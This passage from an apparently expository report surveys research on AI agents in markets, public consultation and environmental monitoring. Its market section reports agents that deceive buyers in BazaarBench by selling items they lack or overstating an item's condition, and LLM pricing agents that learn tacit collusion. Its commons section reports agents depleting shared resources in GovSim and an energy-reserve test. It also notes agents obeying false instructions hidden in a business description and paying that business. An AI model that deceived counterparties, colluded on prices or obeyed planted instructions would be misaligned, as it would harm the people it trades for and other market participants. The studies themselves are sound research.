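In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an AI agent. The customers wanted particular meals or building services, and features such as outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the usual price to the customer, and one that missed any was worth nothing. A customer who required outdoor seating and wanted a meal that usually sold for $20 would therefore gain $22 by buying it for $18, but lose $18 if the restaurant had no outdoor seating.

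When the researchers gave agents the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. When agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models still did better than always choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. But customers did worse when agents received more search results. In one market, increasing the results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

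The agents also chose the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time and usually ignored the third, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its price. Some models sent all their payments to a business that had hidden false instructions in its description, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick. Newer models may do better on all these tests. A marketplace could reduce the advantage of speed by holding all proposals until a deadline.

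In Project Deal, a December 2025 experiment with real goods, AI agents traded for 69 Anthropic employees, who each received $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting them. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals it did not carry out. In two of these, it assigned some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four markets, where the median price was only $12, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying.

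People represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at a company that sells AI agents, so the results may not apply to trades between strangers. But if customers can't tell when their agent is bargaining badly, competition between suppliers will not reliably make agents bargain better.

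In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents trade honestly. They ran simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents for 30 days, then put one of five models in charge of 20 agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers, and did so more often under deadlines.

When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, 33.4 percent of the sellers' agreed deals went through even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition, up from 15.4 percent under ordinary instructions. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from selling goods that the sellers never had.

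Better rules could prevent some of these problems. The simulated platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. A platform that did could stop sellers from promising the same item to more than one buyer. It is harder to prevent sellers from overstating an item's condition, because someone has to inspect the item or handle the complaint.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers also use software to set prices, and this can weaken competition. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day when both charge a high price and $600 a day when they compete. A station that undercuts its rival earns $1,500 a day until the rival responds. If the rival takes a day to respond, the station gains $500. If the rival's software responds after an hour, the station gains only about $21, then loses $400 a day for as long as both prices stay low. Both stations can therefore keep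 prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed that simple programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation and gradually favours the more profitable ones. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

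Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which few real sellers could run. Language models start with general knowledge about business. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on these models also reached high prices without being told to collude, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that the three researchers claim to have run the first experiments on this with language models.

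There is similar evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. But most research covers markets with two sellers, and collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion also weakens when one agent is less patient than another, because the less patient agent gives more weight to the immediate profit from undercutting. Real firms differ in many such ways, though they differ less if they all buy the same pricing system.

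Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally prohibits agreements between competitors, but not high prices that firms reach independently. Authorities have therefore mostly pursued cases involving an agreement or shared data. In 2015 the US Justice Department prosecuted an online poster seller who had agreed with competitors to fix prices and used software to do it. In 2024 it sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords shared confidential data through it. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop RealPage from using competing landlords' current confidential data to set rents.

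California went further with a law, in force since January 2026, that makes it easier to sue over shared pricing algorithms. But none of these measures settles what to do when separate systems learn on their own to keep prices high. That is much harder for a court to remedy than data sharing, which it can order a company to stop.

### When many traders use similar models

Similar AI systems can also cause trouble in financial markets without raising prices. Suppose 100 funds each have a 5 percent chance of selling a certain bond on any day. If they decide independently, about five sell each day, and the chance that 20 or more sell on the same day is less than one in a million. If they all follow the same model, an average of five still sell each day, but on one day in 20 all 100 sell at once, and there may be few buyers.

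The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, listed such correlations among the main risks in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It also warned about dependence on a few suppliers. In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness shared by widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risks in the same way and to make a crisis worse by reacting alike.

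These are warnings about what could happen, not measurements of harm that AI has caused. Funds also copied one another long before AI. Firms that give the same model different data and goals may trade differently. But a fund can't detect the danger by testing only its own model, because the danger depends on which models other funds use. Regulators can collect that information from all the funds and require firms to plan for a day when everyone sells.

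### What markets would still need from courts and states

Krier wants agents to negotiate much of what regulation now settles, but he does not expect them to replace the state. He wants the state to define property rights, enforce contracts and protect people from violence. A truck company that agreed to a clean-air fee and then refused to pay would still face a court. He also accepts that no deal can prevent someone from releasing a dangerous pathogen.

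As with climate policy, a government can also go back on its promises, and no higher authority can force it to keep a bargain. Krier hopes that automated audits and public records of agents' deals would make breaking a promise politically damaging, but that works only where voters or judges can hold the government to account.

Agents also create new legal problems. Shahidi and colleagues expect markets to need a reliable way to identify the person or company behind each agent, since one person could otherwise pose as thousands. They also warn that a platform's own agent may steer customers towards options that benefit the platform, and suggest that regulators may have to require platforms to allow outside agents.

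Legislators have begun to address who pays when an agent causes harm. A 2024 European Union directive extends liability for defective products to software and its updates. But many disputes will involve agents that work as designed and still make a bad deal, like the one that bought the second snowboard. Letting buyers cancel every such purchase would give sellers little reason to deal with agents, but few people would let an agent spend much of their money if they could never cancel.

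## How AI affects civil society and public consultation

A government that limits smoke by regulation, instead of leaving neighbours to bargain over it, has to find out who minds the smoke and how much. It learns this largely from civil society. Associations show officials that people will give time or money to a cause. Campaigners gather complaints from people who would never have written alone, and reporters check the claims and let readers know that others are worried too. Consultations give all of them a formal way to tell the government their views. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, every permit decision for a large polluting plant must be open to public comment for a set period. However, Michaels (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, reports that people's influence on these decisions varies greatly from place to place.

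### What a letter reveals

Writing to an official takes effort, so someone who does it probably cares about the issue. Consider a hypothetical air district of 100,000 residents, 10,000 of whom care about a proposed rule. If 20 percent of those who care write a letter and 1 percent of the others do, the district receives 2,900 letters, 69 percent of them from people who care.

If AI makes letters so easy to write that 40 percent of people who care and 20 percent of the indifferent send one, the ratio between those rates falls from 20 to 2. The district receives 22,000 letters, but only 18 percent come from people who care.

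The total number of letters also becomes less useful. If the number of people who care doubled to 20,000, the district would have received 66 percent more letters before AI, which officials would notice. With AI, it would receive 9 percent more, which officials could easily attribute to chance or a busy campaigner. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, made the same point in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, saying that consultation relies on some friction and that AI can cut the effort to zero.

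But the effort of writing also filters out people who care and have no free evening. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed for the same article, said that online commenting during the pandemic brought in shift workers, carers and people with disabilities. Suppose 30 percent of the retired people who care used to write, but only 2 percent of the shift workers who care. If AI raises both figures to 40 percent and the indifferent stay silent, the letters will represent public concern more accurately than before. How well letters reflect that concern therefore depends heavily on whether campaigns use AI to collect them from people who barely have an opinion.

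### The campaign against a California air rule

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted on rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. The rules would have charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold and required heat pumps to reach 90 percent of sales by 2036. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district estimated the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

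Southern California's air board rejected pollution rules by 7 votes to 5 after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, and he did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

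It is unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied that it had after the newspaper's first report, though he said other campaigns were using the company's AI writing tool. He had earlier told a trade magazine that the firm contacted more than half a million people from its database. By those figures, about 4 percent responded, which is plausible for ordinary outreach.

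It is also unclear how many of the named senders knew about their emails. The district's staff contacted 172 of them and got five replies. Two people confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about theirs, though Clevinger suggested those three might have forgotten. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of senders who were unaware could be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. Staff also found several messages from a single CiviClick address made to look as if different people had sent them. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted.

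Klink, a consultant with reason to exaggerate his success, said the platform "made the ultimate difference". Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, which two changed votes would have reversed. But the board was also under other pressure. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an earlier version of the newspaper's report, notes that a US attorney had threatened a legal challenge and that about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Supporters of the rules had also organised letters through appeals such as Earthjustice's *Tell SoCal regulators*. Given these other pressures, nobody can show that the emails changed the outcome, though they may have.

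The board sent the rules back to a committee without a date for returning to them. State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). (Astroturfing means faking grassroots support.)

A similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area ended differently. Ten people named as opponents of air-quality rules said they had never sent the comments, which came from a campaign on another platform that advertises AI. Green (2026) traced oil-company money to a group fighting the region's water-heater rule in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*. In November 2026, the Bay Area Air District's board kept that rule but delayed it by a year and added exemptions. The district's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026) attributes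 the changes to concerns about cost and installation, which many residents and board members shared regardless of whether the comments were genuine.

### Japan's energy plan

Japan's government consulted the public on its seventh Strategic Energy Plan in the winter of 2024–25. The draft already called for maximum use of nuclear power, and a panel of 16 mostly pro-nuclear experts had largely supported it (The Manila Times, 2024). Environmental groups held seminars on the plan's flaws and urged people to submit comments. More than 40,000 comments arrived by the January deadline, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *Japan’s new 2040 energy targets continue reliance on fossil fuels*.

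The industry ministry then looked for people who had sent ten or more comments and found 46, who had sent 3,940 between them, about a tenth of the total. One person had sent 457. These figures come from a Sankei newspaper report that nishio (2025) summarises in *Massive public comment submission with generated AI*. Most of the 3,940 comments opposed nuclear power. The ministry believed the senders had used AI. It found social media conversations in which people prepared drafts with AI, and others in which they worked in shifts.

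Schmitz and colleagues record that officials blocked some submissions by IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and dismissed responses in batches. The final plan kept its commitment to nuclear power.

The flood of repeat comments probably made little difference to that outcome, because more than 36,000 other comments did not change the policy either. Ishii (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate*, describes Japan's public comment system as largely superficial, with officials often recording that they heard people's views but not using them. Arab News Japan (2025) reported that the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a campaign group, accused the government of excluding opinions it did not want to address. If that accusation is right, the 46 repeat senders may have hurt their own cause by giving officials a reason to distrust everyone else.

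### Environmental comments in Germany and local plans in Britain

The dataset of 84 surges in demand for public services includes two more consultations. In Germany, authorities received more and longer comments on environmental impact assessments, the studies of likely damage that developers of large projects must provide to get a permit. Officials again dismissed responses in batches.

German administrative law has long required people to name a representative from among themselves when more than 50 of them submit the same text. The authority may disregard letters that don't name one. Campaigners can now use AI to word every letter differently, so the rule no longer applies to them. But dismissing varied letters in batches is riskier than dismissing copies, because one letter may contain information the others lack, such as a bat colony that the developer's survey missed.

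In Britain, the surge concerned local plans, which set out where a council will allow building. Residents comment on an early draft and again before an independent inspector examines the plan. Comments became longer and more numerous, and officials responded by using AI tools to analyse their sentiment. This saves time, but a sentiment score, like a count of letters, can overstate public anger if AI has made it easy for indifferent people to send angry letters. The inspector must judge whether the plan is sound, which depends more on evidence than on popularity.

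Schmitz and colleagues found that most surges in their dataset came from ordinary people acting in good faith. The German and British examples do not show that AI changed a permit or a plan.

Campaigners were faking public comments before language models were widely available. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal US net neutrality rules were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student had used simple software to send 7.7 million opposing the repeal. Regulators went ahead with the repeal. AI makes such fakes harder to spot because it can word each one differently.

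### Persuasion in experiments and in elections

AI can also change what people think before they write to anyone. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues asked Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris version moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Likely Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump version moved about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

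In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors, AI beat champion debaters at changing minds and was almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people give up nothing by telling a researcher they have changed their minds. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

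AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2024 that when people named a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it briefly with AI, their belief in it fell by about 20 percent on average. The effect lasted at least two months.

Voters are harder to persuade than paid study participants, who have agreed to listen, because voters can ignore a campaign. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. AI may do better than leaflets and phone calls, but voters still have to engage with it. If a conversation with AI changed 3 votes in 100, and a campaign persuaded 2 percent of voters to have one, the campaign would change 6 votes in 10,000, enough to decide only a very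 close election.

### Coordinated AI personas

One operator can use AI to run many fake personas that remember earlier conversations, respond to one another and appear to agree independently. Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026) that such swarms could infiltrate communities and fabricate a consensus. They based this forecast on what the technology can do and did not measure a swarm's effect on an election.

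The closest evidence from a real forum comes from researchers at the University of Zurich, who secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating community in 2024 and 2025. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. After an outcry over the lack of consent, they did not publish the study, so its figures were never peer reviewed. The experiment suggests that invented people can pass unnoticed, but the accounts did not work together as a swarm would.

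Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a propaganda website with links to Russia that began using AI in 2023 to rewrite news articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found samples of them just as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI made the operation more productive, but the study does not show that the articles changed anyone's vote.

A false appearance of consensus could damage collective action even if it changed nobody's own opinion. People already underestimate how many others are willing to contribute to climate action. If fake people created with AI made this willing majority look even smaller, some of its members might stop contributing. An accurate summary of public opinion could encourage more people to contribute.

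### Deliberation with an AI mediator

AI could summarise a group's views by mediating its discussion, which the Stockholm Resilience Centre lists as an example of AI-assisted decisions. The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in 2024. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several group statements, another model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose one by combining the predicted rankings. The members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

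Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in total, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also reflected criticism from the minority. But the AI's lead was modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

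Bowling Green, Kentucky, used AI on a larger scale in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents of the area posted ideas about its future and voted on one another's, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort and summarise the ideas. At least 80 percent of voters supported each of 2,370 ideas. This design avoids part of the problem with letters, because posting an idea 50 times does not add 50 supporters. But the participants chose themselves, and people can easily agree on ideas such as better parks when they are not asked who will pay for them.

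Agreement of this kind does not bind anyone. In the contribution game, ten players could all endorse a statement in favour of contributing, and each would still gain 0.7 by withholding. Talking raised contributions in the laboratory, so a mediator might help. But the Habermas Machine experiments measured opinions without requiring participants to give anything up, and they did not test whether groups would still agree once a real policy placed burdens on some members.

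A public discussion has more lasting effects when an institution commits to acting on the results. In March 2024 Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and, from the people who volunteered, selected about 450 to reflect the population. They discussed online fraud in small video groups moderated by software, and AI summarised the discussions. Most supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements, and that summer the legislature passed a law requiring this. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so the discussion may have influenced the law's content more than the decision to pass one.

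Small groups can also use AI to prepare before they meet officials. A tenants' association that can't afford a consultant could use it to explain a 400-page plan, translate a leaflet or draft an agenda. This would reduce the effort and expense of organising, which Olson thought held large groups back. The Stockholm Resilience Centre describes a planning tool that let non-experts see the trade-offs between new building and nature. Its users said they felt more confident in their decisions, though that does not mean they made better ones. People still need to attend meetings, and fewer may do so if AI isolates them from one another, as Hartzog and Silbey fear.

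### Ways to repair consultation

California has responded with Cabaldon's bill, which passed its final votes 37–0 in the state senate and 74–0 in the assembly (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026) and became law on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The bill excludes AI systems from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in certain laws on open government (Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 1159*, 2026). An agency can therefore ignore a comment from an AI agent acting alone. But a resident who signs a letter written by AI is still a person, and the definition does not help officials tell that resident from an AI agent.

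Other remedies change how officials collect or use comments.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Cost to anonymity | Cost to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by email and a postcode | Letters in the names of people who never sent them | Small | One more step |
| Proof of personhood | Invented people and repeat senders | High with a national identity card, lower with a credential that hides the name | Excludes people without documents or a suitable device |
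| Random selection | Domination by organised groups | Organisers know who took part, but can keep it private | Most people receive no invitation |
| Weighing arguments | Rewards for sheer volume | None | Favours people who know the rules or can get help |

Proof of personhood shows that each participant is a different human being. In a 2024 paper, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed credentials that would prove this without revealing who the person is. Anonymity matters, for example, to a factory worker who objects to a permit for his employer. Hickler warns that fear of data leaks can discourage people from commenting, and prefers light checks such as asking for a postcode.

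A limit of one submission per person would have cut the 3,940 comments from Japan's repeat senders to 46. It would do less about a campaign that gets 20,000 real people to send a prepared letter with a click. In the air district example, all 22,000 letters come from real people, so proof of personhood would leave the ratio at 2. People can also lend their credentials to a campaign or an AI agent.

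Random selection addresses this problem because officials ask people for their views instead of waiting for them to write. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the share who support a rule to within about 3 percentage points, and officials can also ask how strongly they feel. But people with spare time are more likely to accept an invitation, and in a district of 17 million each resident has only a 1-in-17,000 chance of receiving one. Someone who lives beside a proposed chemical plant needs a way to be heard even if they aren't selected, so a sample can supplement open comments but should not replace them.

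Officials who weigh arguments can treat 20,000 copies of one objection as a single objection. AI can help by grouping comments that make the same point in different words, as long as staff check what it leaves out. Treating repeated comments as one works well for facts, since a report that a road floods is equally useful whether it comes from one person or a thousand. It works less well for disagreements about cost. Someone who opposes a $500 fee because he can't afford it may have no other argument, and officials still need to know how many people are in his position.

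## AI and the management of shared environmental resources

After a government has consulted the public and limited pollution or fishing, it still has to get people to obey. Someone has to observe a violation, attribute it to a particular company or boat, notify whoever can stop it, and impose a sanction if the violation continues. The polluter or skipper then has to comply. AI has made observation much cheaper for some resources, but pollution or overfishing can continue if any later step fails.

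### From a satellite image to a repaired methane leak

Methane, the main component of natural gas, traps around 80 times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but it stays in the atmosphere for only about a decade. Stopping leaks therefore slows warming quickly, and companies can often repair large ones at little or no cost. Leaks used to be hard to find because methane is invisible and many wells and pipelines are far from any inspector.

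The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) in 2023 to detect large methane leaks by satellite. Some of the satellites measure sunlight in many narrow bands, a few of which methane absorbs. Standard software highlights places where those bands look unusually dim, but some minerals and structures on the ground look the same, so analysts had to sort through many false detections. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes AI models trained on thousands of plumes that analysts had already verified. The models still raised many false alarms on full satellite images, so the researchers combined several of them, which cut false detections by more than 74 percent.

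In eleven months of use, the AI system UNEP uses to detect methane leaks processed 25,024 images and helped analysts verify 2,851 leaks, and UNEP sent 834 notifications. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), AI lets analysts process 12 to 15 times more data and flags 80 to 85 percent of confirmed detections before an expert looks at them. These are UNEP's own figures, and they leave out any leak that both the software and the analysts missed.

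People still do most of the attribution. Analysts compare each plume with the wind, maps of oil and gas sites, and earlier images of the same place. In the archive that Růžička and colleagues used, at least two analysts had checked every detection, and a third had to confirm it before UNEP notified anyone. These checks matter because an operator who sends out a crew for a false alert has a reason to ignore the next one.

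Most of UNEP's methane alerts get no response. S&P Global's *Global response rate to UNEP methane alerts rises to 12%* (2025) reported that the response rate had risen from 1 percent to 12 percent in a year. By June 2026, UNEP had issued more than 5,000 alerts and the response rate was 13 percent (UNEP, 2026). A response means only that someone investigated the alert and sent information back, so the response rate overstates the share of leaks repaired.

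By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed action on 46 leaks or other large sources of methane in 13 countries (Business News This Week, *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions*, 2026). One source can set off many alerts, so dividing 46 by the 5,000 alerts would understate the success rate. In one of these cases, in Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades and did as much near-term harm as half a million cars.

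UNEP estimates that the sources dealt with by July 2026 had already emitted 1.2 million tonnes of methane. The repairs could prevent more or less than that in future. For comparison, the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts methane emissions from the energy sector at roughly 120 million tonnes a year.

MARS cannot fine anyone. UNEP also runs a voluntary partnership in which oil and gas companies report their emissions, but its members produce only 43 percent of the world's oil and gas. The partnership covers 88 percent of production in Europe, 48 percent in North America and 16 percent in Central Asia, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Emissões de metano não são medidas corretamente, alerta ONU*. Satellites therefore add the most information in regions where little production is covered by voluntary reporting, and alerts may also be least likely to lead to penalties there.

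### Fishing boats that don't broadcast their position

Many large ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position. Fernando Paolo, David Kroodsma and colleagues used AI to find ships in satellite images from 2017 to 2021 and compared the ships they found with transponder records. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, they estimated that 72 to 76 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking systems. A vessel missing from those systems may still be fishing legally, because many countries do not require their boats to broadcast.

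A radar image shows that a boat is there but not who owns it, so a coast guard usually has to send a patrol. AI can help those patrols catch more offenders. Suppose a ministry can afford ten patrols a month, and a patrol that searches at random catches an offender one time in 20. The ministry then catches one offender every two months on average. If satellite detections raise the success rate to one in four, the same number of patrols catches five in two months. Each offender's chance of being caught, and therefore the expected fine, is five times as high.

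Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 suggest that strict rules matter a lot in limiting fishing in protected areas. Using AI and satellite images, Jennifer Raynor and colleagues found very little industrial fishing in marine areas with full or high legal protection. Raphael Seguin and colleagues studied coastal protected areas in general, many of which have weaker rules, and found industrial fishing vessels in about half of them. Satellites can observe both kinds of area equally well, so monitoring can't explain the difference. Strict rules are one explanation, but governments may also find it easier to ban fishing in places where few boats wanted to go.

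The table sets out what AI contributes at each step and what still depends on people.

| Step | What AI contributes | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Searches far more images than analysts could | Images of places that clouds or gaps in satellite coverage hide |
| Attribute | Matches a plume or boat with maps and records | The name of an owner who appears in no record |
| Notify | Sends alerts sooner and drafts the evidence | A person whose job is to answer them |
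| Sanction | Ranks cases and assembles files | Legal authority and independent courts |
| Comply | Checks later images to see whether the leak has stopped | Money for repairs, or a reason to make them |

### Bellanca's argument about the limits of information

Bellanca (2025) argues that better monitoring often fails to protect the environment because institutions do not turn knowledge into decisions. He writes that a government needs reliable information, inspectors and courts independent enough to correct failures, and leaders who face consequences for environmental damage. *The Structural Feasibility of Environmental Governance under Power Concentration in the Anthropocene* is a University of Florence working paper and had not been peer reviewed.

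He argues that none of these capacities can make up for the loss of another, so a country with weak courts gains little from better satellites. He also argues that concentrating power tends to destroy at least one of them. Officials whose careers depend on the central government pass on less bad news, inspectors avoid confrontation, and loyal politicians advance ahead of effective ones. These capacities return slowly once lost, because people who learned to avoid conflict still run the agencies.

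Brazil's satellites provided frequent warnings of forest clearing. From the mid-2000s to 2012, deforestation in the Amazon fell by more than 80 percent as the government strengthened enforcement, expanded protected areas and restricted credit. After 2019, deforestation rose sharply although the same satellites were still working. The government had cut the environmental agencies' budgets, replaced their leaders and weakened their operations.

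But monitoring did contribute to the earlier success. Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha studied what happened when clouds blocked the satellites' view. Where clouds hid more of the forest, the authorities issued fewer fines and people cleared more trees. Cloud cover does not depend on who is president, so this is good evidence that information reduces deforestation when an agency is willing to act on it.

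After a new government took office in Brazil in January 2023, clearing in the Amazon fell from about 11,600 square kilometres in the year to July 2022 to about 5,800 in the year to July 2025. This fits Bellanca's claim that politics determines how useful the satellites are, but not his claim that enforcement recovers slowly. However, Brazil's agencies may have kept enough experienced staff to recover faster than others would.

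China is a harder case for the theory, because power there is highly concentrated and air quality in several major regions improved during the 2010s. Bellanca replies that such gains are fragile, since local officials can manipulate the figures and the central government can change its priorities. Automatic monitors have made manipulation harder. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that when China introduced them, reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35 percent. The central government had been receiving false information, and the monitors corrected much of it without any change in who held power.

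The Paris climate agreement does not fit the theory well either. Bellanca contrasts it with the Montreal Protocol, which had much poorer monitoring but could restrict trade with countries that had not joined. The contrast illustrates well why information can't replace enforcement. But he describes enforcement under Paris as extremely decentralised, so concentrated power can't have weakened it. The free-riding that Barrett described is a better explanation for the weak enforcement.

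The methane figures also suggest that concentrated power is a poor guide to which countries will respond to alerts. The countries that reached a response rate of 80 percent between June and November 2026 were Azerbaijan, Canada, Iraq and Libya, according to Business News This Week. They have very different political systems, and Azerbaijan's is highly centralised. A government that controls its national oil company can order it to answer an alert. The figures do not refute Bellanca, because answering an alert is much easier than penalising a powerful company over many years.

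### When AI agents share a lake or a battery

AI agents may come to manage shared resources themselves, for instance by deciding when a household draws power from a neighbourhood battery. Researchers have therefore tested whether groups of agents use such resources sustainably. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built the best-known test, GovSim, in 2024. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Every month, each agent chooses how much to catch, and then the group talks. The remaining stock doubles each month, up to the lake's limit.

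The five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month forever, because the 50 tonnes left in the lake grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tonnes instead, only 40 tonnes are left, and they grow back to 80. The next month's catch leaves 20 tonnes, which grow back to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake.

The researchers tested 15 language models on this game and on similar ones about grazing and pollution. Most groups destroyed their resource. Even with the best model, the resource lasted the full 12 months in less than 54 percent of runs. Groups did better when the researchers prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest current systems would do.

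*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) removed the conversation and made the sustainable level easier to calculate. Four copies of the same model each managed a home that produced surplus electricity by day and needed more at night. The homes shared a reserve that held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and refilled fastest when half full. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity, but they did not ask agents to preserve the reserve.

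After using its own daytime surplus, each home still needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night, or 11 for the group. The researchers then varied how fast the reserve refilled. In the scarcest version, the reserve could supply at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, so each home had to save about 0.46 kilowatt-hours, less than 5 percent of its night-time demand, to keep use sustainable.

The table shows how far the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest, averaged over 24 rounds. A value of 0 means the agents used the reserve sustainably.

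| Demand compared with the fastest refill rate | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% below | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 10% above | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 20% above | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| 20% above, with more reasoning | 46.3% | 10.2% | 58.1% |

In the version with the greatest scarcity, agents that reasoned little effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. This hurt the agents themselves, since more than 93 percent of the expensive back-up power they needed came in the second half of the run. More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal but made no significant difference to the other two models.

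The researchers also calculated that purely self-interested players would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 percent of the one before. At 90 percent, they would run it down about as far as Grok did. The agents therefore did worse than patient, self-interested players would have, but the study doesn't show whether they were impatient, misunderstood how the reserve refilled, or expected the others to take too much.

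People also overuse shared resources in experiments when they can't talk to one another, so the result may be due as much to the rules as to AI. The study tested only three models, two of them small, low-cost versions, and had no human players for comparison.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave agents some of the tools that Ostrom observed in successful communities. Agents could give up some of their earnings to punish others, learn from those who earned more, and propose and vote on a shared rule each round. The researchers did not tell the agents how their choices would affect their earnings. They measured harvests against the largest harvest the resource could sustain, and counted a group as surviving until the resource collapsed or a member starved.

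In a preliminary test with ten simple programmed agents, cooperation faded after the researchers removed punishment. Language models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation, but punishment and learning from others could help cooperation develop across models. Given these differences, an agent may behave well in a group built on the same model but badly in a mixed group, and these results do not rule that out.

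### When people delegate a shared risk

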